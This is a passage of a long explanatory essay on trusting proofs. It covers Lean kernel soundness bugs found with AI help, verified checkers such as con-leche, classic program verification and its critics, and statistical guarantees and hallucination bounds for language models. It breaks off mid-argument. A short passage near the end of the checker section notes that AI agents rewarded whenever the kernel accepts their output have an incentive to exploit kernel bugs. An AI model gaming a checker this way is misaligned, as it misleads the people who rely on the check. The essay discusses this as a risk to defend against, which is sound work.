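The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt "honest" if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and "malicious" if it is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in one file, the other party supplies the proof in another, and comparator processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the machine. The tool's documentation, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, lists the conditions for trusting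 the result, including that the sandbox works and that the Lean kernel is correct.

A kernel is broken if it accepts a proof of False, the statement whose type should have no terms. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such proof yields a "proof" of any theorem.

In March 2026 Stérin and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to do this. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel and two in an independent checker for Lean proofs. One search with one model could not rule out bugs in Lean's kernel, and on 22 July the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug there that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was mild. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already existed, and the bug did not affect comparator.

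The next bug did affect comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

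The bug was in how the kernel handled nested definitions like the folders above. In some of them, the kernel dropped a component before checking its type, so a component that made no sense could get through. Lean's front end, which translates what users type into terms, does check that component, so an ordinary proof would not have triggered the bug. Someone had to bypass the front end and send the definition directly to the kernel. Some users therefore suggested restricting the features that make this possible. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files by hand, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

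The disproof had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda accepted it because of a different bug. The official kernel did not check one expression, while nanoda checked it but missed another kind of mistake. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though the model may have seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested instead that models able to find such bugs had only just become available.

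People found more bugs as soon as they looked. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The notes for the August release list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

In September a nonsensical proof of a true theorem appeared to pass Lean's checks, though the kernel was not at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the proof with the blue check marks that Lean displays next to a finished theorem. The security firm had found a bug in a basic function that extracts parts of a text, and every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 contained it. Users who rely on the check marks are therefore also relying on that function.

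### Whether proof terms are worth their cost

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, cites the Collatz episode as evidence against Lean's design, which stores proofs so that they can be checked independently. He argues that stored proofs are a useless burden, because the independent checker also accepted the invalid proof. He did not know of any case in which such a checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

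The Collatz case is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. De Moura reports that nanoda also caught all the further bugs that Selsam's search exposed. But these were demonstrations by people hunting for bugs, not cases where a second checker caught a false theorem that someone was relying on, so Paulson's historical point largely holds.

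Paulson makes a stronger argument about the size of kernels. Isabelle and the HOL systems construct nested data types and recursive functions from a few axioms, outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction cannot create a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean and Rocq build much of this machinery into the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in that machinery. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, though he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For most mathematicians, switching would mean giving up Lean's library, Mathlib, which now has 2.5 million lines.

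### Thirty-six checkers and a verified one

The Lean developers responded by adding checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs, had five separate checkers in February, according to a post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). By December it had 36 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*), including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

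A user can get fewer independent checks than the number of checkers suggests, because several are variants of one another. Another, lean4lean, follows the official kernel so closely that Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation", and it had the Collatz bug too. In late November, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted none of the 97 invalid test proofs. The other nine each accepted at least one, and six of them accepted the same one. Checkers need testing even when their descriptions say they are sound. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* says that this program is sound by construction on whatever it accepts, but it accepted two of the invalid proofs. Even a perfect score is limited evidence that a checker is correct, because many of the tests come from known bugs.

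A proof about a checker can show that it will never accept a false theorem, which testing cannot do. Mario Carneiro had been working towards such a proof for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, so Lean can be used to verify it. As of July 2026, the proof of consistency did not yet cover definitions of new data types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

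Breitner looked for a quicker route, and at the end of July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on sets. This would have shown that each proof it accepted was sound, much as a certificate does for a single solver run, but not that the checker was correct in general. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up.

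His next attempt was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof covering everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of that set. False becomes the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, because that proof would have to be a member of a set with no members. No programming mistake in con-leche's checking procedure can therefore make it accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

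Con-leche has been part of Lean since October, along with nanoda, lean4lean and a second verified checker, con-ron. A single command now runs a proof through all of them and the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

### What still has to be trusted

The official Lean kernel checks the proof that con-leche is correct, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Other checkers can recheck the proof. The Lean Kernel Arena includes con-leche's own development among its test files, and one of these checkers, nanoda, accepts it. This makes an unnoticed error much less likely, but someone still has to trust the other checkers.

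The proof covers con-leche's source code, so the Lean compiler or the supporting code for large numbers could still introduce an error when the program runs. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. That proof depends on Aeneas working correctly. The same error is unlikely to be present in both compilers, so a proof that passes both programs is well protected against compiler bugs.

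Trusting Lean requires an assumption about mathematics as well as about software. Gödel also showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean is consistent must assume something Lean cannot prove. Con-leche's proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent when extended with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and this set theory also have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who accepts the set theory therefore has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic on such questions.

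Few specialists worry much about this layer. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Carneiro was less worried that the theory might be inconsistent than that the kernel might not implement it faithfully, because a big program leaves "a lot of room for trivial errors". The Collatz bug was an error of this sort.

Running several checkers helps most against accidents. If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a thousand and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. But their mistakes are often related, because programmers copy each other's code and get the same difficult rules wrong. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker who is looking for bugs. The attacker needs one bug in each checker and a proof that uses them all, as the Collatz disproof did with two. If con-leche is one of the checkers, the attacker also needs a flaw in a compiler,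 the hardware or the proof about con-leche.

So far, the attackers have been people deliberately looking for bugs. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But agents rewarded whenever the kernel accepts their output have an incentive to find one. Running extra checkers helps guard against this and takes little computation for proofs of ordinary size.

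Checking the largest proofs takes a lot of memory and processing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls running out of memory when he tried to compile it, and finishing only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard's first question about any such proof is whether the formal statement matches the theorem, which no kernel can check. The longest proofs are also the hardest for people to read, and at least one already exceeds 50 million lines. De Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to developments of this size.

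## How programs and chips are verified, and what the proof leaves out

Con-leche, the verified checker, is written in Lean, so Lean can prove theorems about it directly. Most programs that people want to verify are written in languages such as C or Java, and they rely on compilers, libraries and hardware that nobody has verified. Engineers use three main methods on such systems.

| Method | What people supply | Output on success | Output on failure |
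|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive verification | The program, a statement of what it should do, and a hint for each loop | A proof for every permitted input | A step that the tool could not prove |
| Model checking | A description of the system's possible states and steps, and a property | Confirmation that no reachable state violates the property | A sequence of steps that violates it |
| Abstract interpretation | The program, and a choice of which facts to track | Confirmation that certain errors cannot occur | A list of places where they might occur |

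### A proof about binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the item could be:

```
low = 0;  high = length - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2          (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

Deductive verification begins with a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. Here the precondition is that the list a is sorted in increasing order. The postcondition is that if the program returns a position, the key is at that position, and if it returns "not found", the key is not in the list. Tony Hoare set out rules for such proofs in 1969, and Tušil writes in *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper* that many verification tools still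 build on them.

The loop is the difficult part, because the number of passes depends on the input. The prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. For binary search, the invariant is that if the key is in the list at all, it is somewhere from position low to position high. The proof then has three parts:

- At the start, low and high span the whole list, so the invariant holds.
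- If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore discards only items that cannot match. The same argument works in the other direction.
- If the loop ends without returning a position, low is greater than high. No positions are left between them, so the key is not in the list.

The proof also has to show that mid is a valid position. Since low ≤ high, the sum low + high lies between 2 × low and 2 × high, so half of it lies between low and high. Each pass removes at least the item at mid, so the loop must eventually stop. An SMT solver can check most steps of this kind, but a person usually has to think of the invariant. If the invariant is too weak, the tool will fail to verify the program even if it is correct.

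Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct in *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it. It still had a bug, as Bloch (2006) explains in *Extra, Extra*, and so did the version Bloch wrote for Java's standard library. The program finds the middle of a range by adding the positions of its two ends, low and high, and halving the sum. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000, their sum is 2,600,000,000, which is too large, so the computer subtracts 2³² and gets −1,694,967,296. Half of that is −847,483,648. No list has a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error, and a C program may do anything.

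The bug only appears in lists of about a billion items or more, a size that was inconceivable in the 1980s. It stayed in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. One fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1,300,000,000 here and never produces a number larger than high. Bloch also suggested a fix for C, but two years later a reader pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee it would work.

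Every step of the proof above is valid for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. The mistake is assuming that "+" in Java always means mathematical addition. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would also require a proof that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and a solver could return the two values above as a counterexample.

The assumption about "+" was part of the program's trusted base. For a running system, the trusted base also includes the verifier's description of the programming language, the libraries and the operating system. A specification gap can exist even if the whole trusted base is correct. If the key occurs several times in the list, the postcondition allows the program to return any of its positions, so a user who wants the first matching record may get the fourth even though the proof is valid.

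### Model checking and abstract interpretation

In chips and network protocols many parts act at once, and a fault may appear only when events happen in an unusual order. Suppose two programs, A and B, share a printer, and each checks that the printer is free before taking it. A model checker starts from the initial state and finds every state that one step can lead to, then every state one step further on, until there are no new ones. On one path, A sees a free printer, B sees a free printer, A takes it and B takes it. The tool reports those four steps, so the engineer can see what went wrong. If the designer combines checking and taking into a single step, no path leads to a state where both programs have the printer.

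The number of states can double with every bit of memory, so a circuit with 100 bits may have about 10³⁰ states. Model checkers handle this by representing a huge set of states with one formula. Some instead use a SAT solver to check whether any sequence of, say, 50 steps leads to a bad state, which leaves longer sequences unchecked.

Chip makers have a strong reason to pay for such methods, because they cannot replace a faulty circuit with a software update. A faulty division circuit in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million in 1994. For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel's engineers verified the part of the processor that executes instructions by running the circuit on formulas instead of particular numbers. The work took about twenty person-years, and the engineers dropped their usual coverage-driven testing of that part.

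Model checkers often examine a design, and programmers then write the real code by hand. Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers in agreement, has a formal specification, but production versions still have bugs. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells testing, attributes this to the programmers' own assumptions and to the parts of a real system that the specification leaves out. Many checks also cover only a fixed number of servers. Veil, a tool built on Lean, can prove a protocol correct for any number of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Veil's developers used it on a protocol called Rabia and found an inconsistency in an earlier verification that two other tools had missed.

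Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on approximations that include every value a variable could have. The user doesn't have to supply invariants or a separate model. The simplest approximation is a range. In binary search, low and high each lie between 0 and about 2.1 billion, so their sum lies between 0 and about 4.3 billion. This range exceeds the signed 32-bit limit, so the analyser raises an alarm on the line with the bug.

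The analyser also raises an alarm on the repaired line. Because it has only the two ranges, it can't rule out that low and high − low are both 2.1 billion, which would make low + (high − low) / 2 about 3.2 billion. That can't happen in a real run, so the alarm is false. An analyser that also tracks linear inequalities between variables can show that the line doesn't overflow, but it takes more time and memory. The method can be very effective when it tracks the right facts. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée showed that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero. It took 80 minutes and raised no false alarms. This result doesn't show that the software steers the aircraft correctly, because Astrée doesn't check that.

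### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can verify every program automatically, even if it combines the strengths of these methods. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Turing proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, by pron, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a program M halts on an input x. Then someone could write a program G that takes the text of a program y and uses H to find out whether y halts when given its own text. G loops forever if y would halt, and halts if y would not. When run on its own text, G would therefore halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction,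 so H cannot exist.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "open". For any program M and input x, we could write a new program that runs M on x, hides whatever M prints, and then prints "open". The new program prints "open" exactly when M halts on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for the other properties that Rice's theorem covers.

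The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, or from building a tool that sometimes returns "don't know" or raises false alarms, as abstract interpretation does. It also does not apply to systems with a fixed, finite number of states, so a model checker can always finish in principle. A real computer has finite memory, but it has far too many states to search them all in practice.

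### Verified systems and what they cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the memory and the processor. A team in Australia finished its proof in Isabelle in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. It took around 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Testing and use had already exposed 16 bugs, and the verification found another 144. The theorem states that the C code does only what the specification permits. It originally assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. For some processors, later work linked the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

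CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq. The proof guarantees that if a C program has a well-defined meaning, the compiled version behaves as the original allows. By 2009 the project had 42,000 lines of Coq, about three-quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years.

Amazon's access checker needs almost no human work per proof, because people wrote the translation into formulas once and the solver now does the proving. By 2022 AWS was running about a billion such solver queries a day. For Cedar, a newer language for access rules, AWS used Lean to prove the soundness of the tool that checks rules for errors before they are used. That proof took 18 person-days, according to de Moura's lecture slides, *Lean* (2026).

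In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude, a language model with no special training in theorem proving, convert the widely used C compression library zlib to Lean. The result is called lean-zip. De Moura describes how Claude first wrote a readable version that passed zlib's existing tests, then proved that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompressing the result returns the original data. The size limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) show that by June the theorem had no fixed limit and covered any data within a maximum size chosen by the user.

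The theorem would also hold for two functions that leave every file unchanged. It does not prove that the compressed file is smaller or that other programs can read it, so users still depend on the tests and other theorems for that.

### Where the failures were

In April the blogger kirancodes put lean-zip through a much harsher test, described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know the code was verified. In about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the code more than 105 million times on malformed input. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere.

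The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code behind every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If the size listed in a file was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped around to 23, just as low + high wraps around in binary search. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read an enormous amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The second fault was in lean-zip's own code for opening archives. Claude had proved nothing about this code, which used the size listed in the file without checking it, so a false size could make the program run out of memory and crash.

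The original C version of zlib has had memory errors in its core code. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists recent fixes, including some for bugs that could make the library write past the end of a buffer or read before the start of its input.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported older evidence of the same kind about compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, a generator that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for a result that differed from the rest. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

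CompCert was one of the 11. The researchers found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in its front end, which Leroy's team had not verified. One made the compiler treat a comparison with −1 as if negative numbers did not exist. Two further bugs, which the next tool in the chain caught, came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, though it found some in the optimisation stages of every other compiler. By early 2011 the researchers had tested CompCert for about six processor-years and could find no more wrong code in its development version. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so this result doesn't cover them. *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (Cuoq, 2011) reports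 that Csmith has also found bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs.

Compilers read a file and write a file, whereas a distributed system also has to survive crashes and lost messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

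| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted run could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |

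None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and where comparable unverified systems have many bugs. Most came from a false assumption about something outside the proof. Chapar's algorithms, for example, assumed a network that never loses or duplicates messages, but its servers communicated over one that can do both. In Verdi, a server crashed if another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function called itself once for every missing entry and ran out of memory. The function came from verified code, but the proof had treated memory as unlimited, much as the binary-search proof treats integers as unlimited.

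The IronFleet case shows that people can disagree about whether something is a bug. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes repeated requests, and the altered system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not think removing repeated requests was part of the property they had proved. They added a comment to the code to make that clear.

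Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes. They did not search operating systems, proof checkers or hardware for bugs, so their study can't show how often those parts fail.

### The objection that programs cannot have real proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read its proof, restated it and used it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. A published proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They wrote that a program's proof can never earn trust in this way because it is long and dull, so nobody will read it. They expected that even if someone built an automatic verifier, it would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program.

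seL4 and CompCert have shown that prediction to be wrong. Hardly anyone reads their proofs, but a proof assistant checks every step, which human readers of a long proof rarely do. People still have to read the specification and the list of assumptions, and the exchange about IronFleet was a social process of just the kind that the 1979 paper describes. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper at the time, credits it with excellent observations. But in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he objects that it set sensible engineering against a form of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

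Another of the paper's arguments has held up better. De Millo and colleagues denied that engineers could verify a large system by adding up proofs of small algorithms. An algorithm has a short specification that stays the same for decades, whereas real software has a long one that changes all the time. Their example was the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. The best-known verified systems are kernels, compilers and compression libraries, which all have fairly stable specifications. The proofs can also be far longer than the code. Lecture slides from the University of Washington put Verdi's version of Raft at about 1,000 lines of code and 35,000 lines of proof, with some of the proof unfinished. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton, who co-wrote the original paper with two others, agreed with a colleague that verification of large systems was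 still rare.

Language models are making the proofs faster to write. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics in one of the company's papers took only one to two times as long as writing the paper, and exposed a bug. Specifications can also be shorter if a slow, simple program serves as the specification for a fast one. De Moura wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree, and an AI wrote 70 lines containing a faster version and a proof that the two always give the same result. But Lipton was still asking in 2019, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Using a simple program as the specification won't help much with a payroll, because someone still has to write down the 3,000 rates correctly.

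The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and we can learn only from experience how it will behave. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

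In a 1989 letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues replied that nobody in the field had promised absolute certainty about hardware, and called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised it. Hoare's 1969 paper does state that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless. He objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

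The logician Jon Barwise thought both sides were partly right. He argues in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that a proof of correctness is a theorem about a mathematical model of the computer, and that no proof can establish that the model fits the machine. This limit applies whenever engineers use mathematics to describe the physical world, but they can still have good evidence that a model fits. Computers are a favourable case because people designed them and understand them well.

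In a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", distinguished two specifications for a program that directs aircraft to land. The first covers what the program outputs, such as never clearing an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions. A proof can cover the second specification too, but only if it includes a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave, and the conclusion will be no more reliable than that theory.

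The failures found since then support Fetzer's distinction between the model and the machine. They give no reason to abandon verification, since the verified parts in these studies held up much better than comparable unverified code. But the distinction does mean that engineers have to test the assumptions behind a proof. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test the specification, the verifier and the code at the boundary, rather than the verified code itself. These tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs the researchers found.

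## What can be promised about a trained model

The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and engineers could in principle prove that it does so correctly. That proof would not establish whether the model's answers are true, because the answers depend on the numbers in the tables, which came from training rather than from a programmer. Most of what anyone can promise about a trained model therefore rests on test results and on theorems about what those results imply. Researchers can also prove things about the numbers themselves, but so far only for much smaller networks and much narrower questions.

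### From weights to text

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. A language model uses its weights to turn a text into a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The surrounding program draws tokens one at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

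The first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches the model to assign high probability to real text. For each token in the training text, the program computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.22 if the probability was 0.8, and 1.90 if it was 0.15. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss does not measure whether the text is true, so the model learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia only because people usually write that it is.

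Later training on rated replies adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. This can greatly change the model's behaviour, but the scores cover only the replies that came up during training.

These scores have to take the place of a specification, because most requests have none. The postcondition for binary search fits in a sentence, but no one can write a formula that separates good replies to a customer's complaint from bad ones. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes problems whose solution is defined only through data, such as recognising speech, from reasoning problems, where clear rules determine the correct answers. A language model handles both kinds. Even where a rule exists, as in arithmetic, a person cannot tell whether the model follows it by reading its billions of weights.

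### Promises that come from data

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 requests and it handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A model with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

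The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that someone recognises every failure, and that the test requests are a random sample of the ones users will send. Three thousand requests made by filling in 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials.

Learning theory tries to bound a model's error rate from the training data, without a separate test. If someone fixes a function in advance and measures its error rate on n independent examples, the true error rate is probably within about 1/√n of the measured one, as György and colleagues explain. With 10,000 examples, there is at most a 5% chance that the true rate is more than 1.2 percentage points higher. But training chooses the function after seeing the examples, so a low error rate may mean only that the model has memorised them. The bound must therefore hold for every function that training could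 have chosen. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the simplest bound of this kind needs about 55 trillion independent examples to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. Tighter bounds exist, but in practice developers test a large model on many benchmarks, add data where it does badly, and train it again.

Calibration is a promise that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 900 are right, but calibration doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't make a forecast useful. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who gives the annual average every day is calibrated too. Later training can damage calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was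 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, the kind of training by feedback described above.

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers with a stated chance of containing the right one. Suppose a network names the animal in a photo, and someone has 99 labelled photos that it was not trained on. The method works as follows:

- For each of the 99 photos, compute a score equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct animal.
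- Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.7.
- For a new photo, list every animal whose score would be at most 0.7, which means every animal with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives dog 0.55, wolf 0.35 and fox 0.10, the list is dog and wolf.

When the new photo's score is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the list contains the correct animal. This works even for a bad network, though the lists will be long. But the 90% is an average over all photos, so if four-fifths of them show dogs, the list could include the right animal for every dog and for only half of the other animals. The method is also harder to apply to free text, where there is no small set of possible answers to score.

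### Different requests and longer tasks

All these promises depend on future requests resembling the ones in the data. Suppose a model never fails in English but fails on 20% of requests in Welsh. It passes 3,000 tests in English, and then a Welsh council adopts it and sends half its requests in Welsh. The model now fails on 10% of requests, a hundred times the upper limit from the test. Its confidence scores and conformal lists can become unreliable for the same reason. An attacker searches for requests that fail, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed.

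The drop can be large even on simple tasks. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on simple reasoning problems that such networks can represent. Some of the trained networks solved new problems from the training distribution perfectly, but did no better than chance on the same kind of problem drawn from another distribution.

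Reliability also depends on the length of the task. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all steps in a 1,000-step task succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the model would need to get 99.999% of steps right.

Success rates on real tasks can be much higher than this, because failures tend to cluster and many mistakes can be repaired. Suppose the model makes no mistakes in 99 tasks out of 100 and gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the other. It still averages 99.9% per step, but it completes 99% of tasks. Or suppose errors are independent, but a test after each step catches 99% of them and the model then corrects those. The success rate over 1,000 steps also rises to about 99%. The per-step rate alone is therefore not enough to work out how often a long task will succeed.

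### What the hallucination theorems prove

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood in a model's output. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under some conditions, a pretrained model must hallucinate at a certain rate even if its training data contain no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose each training document states one such fact, and 20% of the documents state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of future documents will state a fact that is not in the training data. A model that only repeated its training data would be miscalibrated, because it would give 100% of its probability to facts that make up only about 80% of real text. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements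 that are not in its training data. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

The exact bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones and n is the number of documents. It also requires that the unseen statements be, on average, equally likely to be true. Another version makes a weaker assumption about how probability is spread over the facts, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that it becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough.

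The constant 300 makes the bound useless for some natural examples, such as birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero when M is 20%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a sharper version that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". For birthdays, the third term shrinks to 2/364. With a billion training examples and 20% of facts appearing once, a calibrated model answers wrongly at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, because another correction term is larger for small training sets. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above 20%, so the bound can't be improved much.

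They derive this from a more general theorem, which compares producing true statements with recognising them. Let E be the number of possible false statements. The model can serve as a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. The theorem tests this judge on an even mix of true statements and random false ones:

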